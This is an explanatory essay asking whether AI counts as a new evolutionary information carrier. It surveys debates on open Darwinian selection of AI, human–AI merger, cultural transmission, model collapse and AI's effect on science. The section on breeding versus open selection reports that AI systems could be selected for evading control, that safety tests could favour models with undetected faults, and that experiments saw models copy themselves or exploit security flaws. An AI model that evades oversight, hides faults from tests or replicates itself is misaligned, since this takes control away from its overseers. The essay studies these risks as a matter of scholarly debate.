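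AI could count as a new carrier even though a model is a file of numbers in digital memory. Speech also depends on an older carrier, the brain, and it counts separately because it gave information a new way to move between brains. A model differs from other files because a computer can run it to answer questions that nobody has answered in writing.

### Less storage but better copying

AI falls short on storage. At about 2 bits per parameter, even a trillion-parameter model holds less than the compressed text of a large library. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to market prices, which leave out most of what buyers and sellers know but keep enough to be useful. A model likewise loses much of its training text, but people can use what remains in new ways, such as condensing ornate prose into plain language.

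AI does much better on copying. Nobody can copy a friend's knowledge of French directly, but anyone who has the file of a model that translates French can copy the file. At 16 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 16 trillion bits. The typical American home connection described earlier could download it in about 17 hours, and the copy would translate as well as the original. Computers could already share a few narrow skills this way, such as speech recognition, and large models extend this to a wide range of skills.

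The fast copying works only between machines. A person who wants to learn from a model still has to read or listen, at a few dozen bits per second. Developers also usually fix a model's parameters before release, so a useful idea from one conversation doesn't reach other copies unless someone saves it in notes or in the training data for a later model.

### Breeding or open selection

AI developers produce many versions of a model, test them and build on those that score well. In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned that this kind of development could turn into uncontrolled Darwinian evolution. In their "breeder" scenarios, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In their "ecosystem" scenarios, AI systems copy themselves in an open environment, and the ones that are best at it become more common.

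The warning that evolving AI may soon emerge draws on decades of experiments with digital organisms. In one system, Tierra, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites that used other programs' copying code appeared without anyone specifying what should evolve. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI could evolve much faster than living things because it could inherit acquired traits and improve by design instead of relying on random mutations. Attempts to control such systems would also favour those that evade control, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

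The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks this danger is further off. In an earlier paper, whose abstract appears in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he and Simon Friederich argued that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. Companies and customers mostly want obedient, helpful AI, so they select for those traits. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry applies this argument to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues regard as a step towards open selection. Its agents rewrite their own code, but people chose the programming tests that determine which agents have offspring.

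Müller and colleagues answer that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect human control, while developers select AI for intelligence, which may affect it. Boudry points out that chess programs have surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so this is weak evidence about whether people can control agents that run code and use the internet.

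The two sides also disagree about deception. In biology, a deceiver gains by leaving more offspring. *What Does AI Want?* (Boudry) argues that a released model has no such stake, because its future copying doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. This argument is less convincing for models still in development. If developers release the version that looks safest in tests, a version with a fault the tests miss is more likely to be released than one with a fault they catch. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) similarly argues that testing outward behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. It also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security flaws in other computers, but accepts that this is not yet evolution.

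Boudry describes today's AI better, since neither side identifies a population of AI systems already evolving outside human control. It is harder to say how close we are to such a population. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need a measurable way to decide when an AI deployment is evolvable enough to require controls.

AI can be an information carrier whether people select which systems survive or selection is open. Print spreads knowledge even though readers and publishers decide which books survive. Open selection would make AI a separate line of evolution, but it would favour whatever spreads, which may not be useful knowledge. AI could therefore evolve faster without helping anyone make discoveries.

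### Humans and AI as one individual

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the biologist Paul Rainey stresses that a major transition need not create a new kind of individual. AI might therefore be a new information carrier without merging with people.

*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) proposes that growing dependence could eventually make humans and AI a single unit of selection. Humans would supply reproduction and energy in this possible future, and AI would handle the information, according to *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025). The institute lists early signs, such as AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers, but calls the idea speculative.

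Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, explains why dependence isn't enough. The combination of human and AI must itself reproduce and pass on its traits. He considers three routes:

- **AI that persists without reproducing.** Current language models broadly fit this description, because developers keep retraining and updating them. They can affect which people thrive, but the human–AI combination has no offspring.
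- **AI that reproduces independently.** Such systems could evolve into partners of humans, as separate microbes once combined to form complex cells.
- **AI that children inherit.** A society might give each child an AI derived from those its parents used. If some combinations left more descendants than others, selection could act on the combination.

The third route would be slow, because each round of selection would take a human generation. Rainey also describes a version that could be faster, based on businesses, which compete but don't normally reproduce. If a company stored its routines and knowledge in an AI system, someone could create a descendant of that company by copying the system into a new office and hiring new staff.

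Building the AI would not necessarily give humans control of such a combination. In the merger that produced complex cells, one microbe gave rise to the nucleus, while the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up like the mitochondrion, essential but subordinate.

AI has not yet created a new kind of individual, so the claim that it is doing so is a forecast. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) accepts that models already copy, vary and undergo selection. It adds that AI's growing complexity and teams of cooperating agents resemble features of past evolutionary transitions, but that similar changes also occur in ordinary evolution.

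### AI as a way of passing on culture

Farrell and colleagues group large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which help people use what others know. They reject the idea that these models are developing into intelligent agents. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a job application, for example, is drawing on letters by millions of earlier writers. Farrell's co-author Cosma Shalizi, writing as CRS (2025), defines a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes between minds, which is close to the definition of an information carrier.

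Farrell and Shalizi's view of AI doesn't lead to Kurzweil's conclusion. Their *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) describes AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution" and places the start of the Singularity two centuries ago. That change involved new institutions, such as large bureaucracies and mass markets, as well as new machines. The history of printing in China and Europe also suggests that a carrier's effects depend on institutions.

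AI systems can add to human culture as well as pass it on. Farrell and colleagues are less convincing about where new ideas come from. They wrote in 2025 that models depended on human innovation because AI was still very far from the human ability to investigate the world and revise beliefs. AI systems such as AlphaEvolve have since found new mathematical results.

In *Machine culture* (2023), Levin Brinkmann and colleagues divide cultural change into variation, transmission and selection, and use the printing press as an example of a change in transmission. Machines now affect all three. Game-playing programs find new strategies, chatbots pass on ideas, and recommendation systems influence which ideas people see.

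The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* reports an earlier experiment in which people copied a better solution from an AI, but later learners didn't adopt it. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a discovery could last. Their 1,155 participants tried to earn points by choosing ten moves through a network of links. The best strategy, which people tend to avoid, was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. A learning program found this strategy in under five minutes of practice on 1,000 networks.

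The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the first eight players were machines. Later players saw the scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing which were machines.

| | Human-only populations | Populations that began with machines |
|---|---|---|
| Never found the best strategy | 14 | 0 |
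| Had it for a time | 1 | 6 |
| Kept it through every later generation | 0 | 9 |

Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the strategy. By the last generation of the mixed populations, every player's chain of teachers led back to a machine. Many could also describe the strategy in words, so they hadn't merely imitated a sequence of moves.

Brinkmann and colleagues expect a machine's discovery to have little lasting influence unless people can easily recognise and learn it, as they could in this task. They contrast Go, where human players have improved by studying AI, with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists use AlphaFold's predictions but have not learned to make them unaided. AI can therefore add to human skill in some fields and leave people dependent on machines in others.

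### Whether AI speeds up discovery

Some of the best evidence that AI can be the next information carrier comes from mathematics. AlphaEvolve beat the best known solutions to about a fifth of the problems its developers tried it on, although people still had to choose the problems and write the code that scored the answers.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof without waiting for an experiment. A new medicine still needs trials in patients, however quickly someone thinks of it.

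AI research is closer to the feedback Kurzweil describes, because AI can help build better AI. But the share of research tasks that AI agents can complete doesn't directly measure how much they speed up research.

Agents' success rates on separate tasks don't show how much sooner discoveries arrive. Suppose a project consists of equally long tasks, done one after another, and people do every task that the agents fail. If the agents' work takes no time, a 25% success rate makes the project 1.33 times as fast, and a 50% rate makes it twice as fast. Checking the agents' work and waiting for computers to finish experiments would reduce the gain, but agents could increase it by trying ideas that nobody would otherwise have had time to test.

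### When models learn from other models

A carrier that speeds up discovery also has to preserve what people and machines discover. As the web fills with AI-generated text, later models will learn partly from the output of earlier ones, and copying errors could build up.

Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words, and a model generates 1,000 words for its successor to learn from. The word has a 37% chance of not appearing. If it doesn't appear, a successor trained only on that sample can't learn it, and neither can any model trained only on the successor's output. Rare knowledge can disappear this way, just as a skill can disappear when only a few people practise it.

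Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found this kind of loss in a small language model. They trained each version on text generated by the previous one. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits. When they kept 10% of the original human text in each round, performance declined only slightly.

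*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) showed that model collapse depends largely on whether generated data replace the old data or are added to them. In the paper's simplest mathematical model, replacing the data each time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so after ten rounds it is ten times as large as after one. If all the old data remain, they dilute the errors added in each round. The total error then grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, and never exceeds about 1.64 times the error after one round. Keeping the old data also prevented collapse in experiments with language models and image generators.

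*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2025) found that models could also learn from generated data without this decline if a checker picked out the good examples. Programs can reliably check formal proofs in mathematics, but no program can establish that an answer in history or politics is right, so developers have to rely more on human sources and judgement in those fields.

### Whether AI narrows science

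Research can also lose variety even when every result is correct. Farrell and colleagues note that models tend to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or new ones, which could draw people towards familiar ideas. As a remedy, they suggest having models with different perspectives debate each other.

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for such narrowing in 41.3 million scientific papers. They report that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics in AI-assisted research was 4.6% smaller, and scientists engaged 22% less with each other's work. One likely reason is that AI works best on topics with plenty of data, which draws researchers to the same topics.

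The productivity figures don't prove that AI caused the difference, because ambitious or well-funded scientists may be more likely to adopt it. Much of the record also predates large language models, so the narrowing may not apply to newer tools.

*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that scientists posted more papers after they began using language models, and cited newer and less well-known work. Individual scientists may therefore read more widely while science as a whole concentrates on fewer topics. Neither study shows that discoveries have increased as fast as papers.

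### Whether AI hastens its successor

The succession claim requires AI to bring forward a new information carrier, meaning something that stores and passes on information in a different way. AI now helps researchers build better AI, but just as a steam-powered press was still a printing press, a better model is not a new carrier.

The arrival of AI itself is better evidence for the claim. Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in the 1950s, but today's language models needed far more computing power and huge amounts of machine-readable text. Computers provided the power and, as Farrell and colleagues stress, the internet provided the text, which people had originally produced with older carriers such as writing and print. We can therefore identify what earlier carriers contributed to AI, which we can't do for the step from DNA to neurons.

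The dates are less helpful. Printing and the first programmable computers were 500 years apart. The wait from those computers to AI was roughly 75 years if AI dates from the large language models of about 2020, or less than 15 if it dates from the perceptron. Both fit the pattern of shrinking waits, so we can't use the pattern to choose between the two dates.

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil expects tiny devices in the brain to connect people's thinking to computers during the 2030s, which would begin the merger of people and AI that he predicts. If people could exchange skills through such a link as easily as computers exchange files, the link would be a new information carrier, and AI might help engineers build it sooner.

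The brain may be the obstacle. If Zheng and Meister are right that people think at only about 10 bits per second, then even with better electrodes, a direct connection between brain and computer would be little faster than a good typist.
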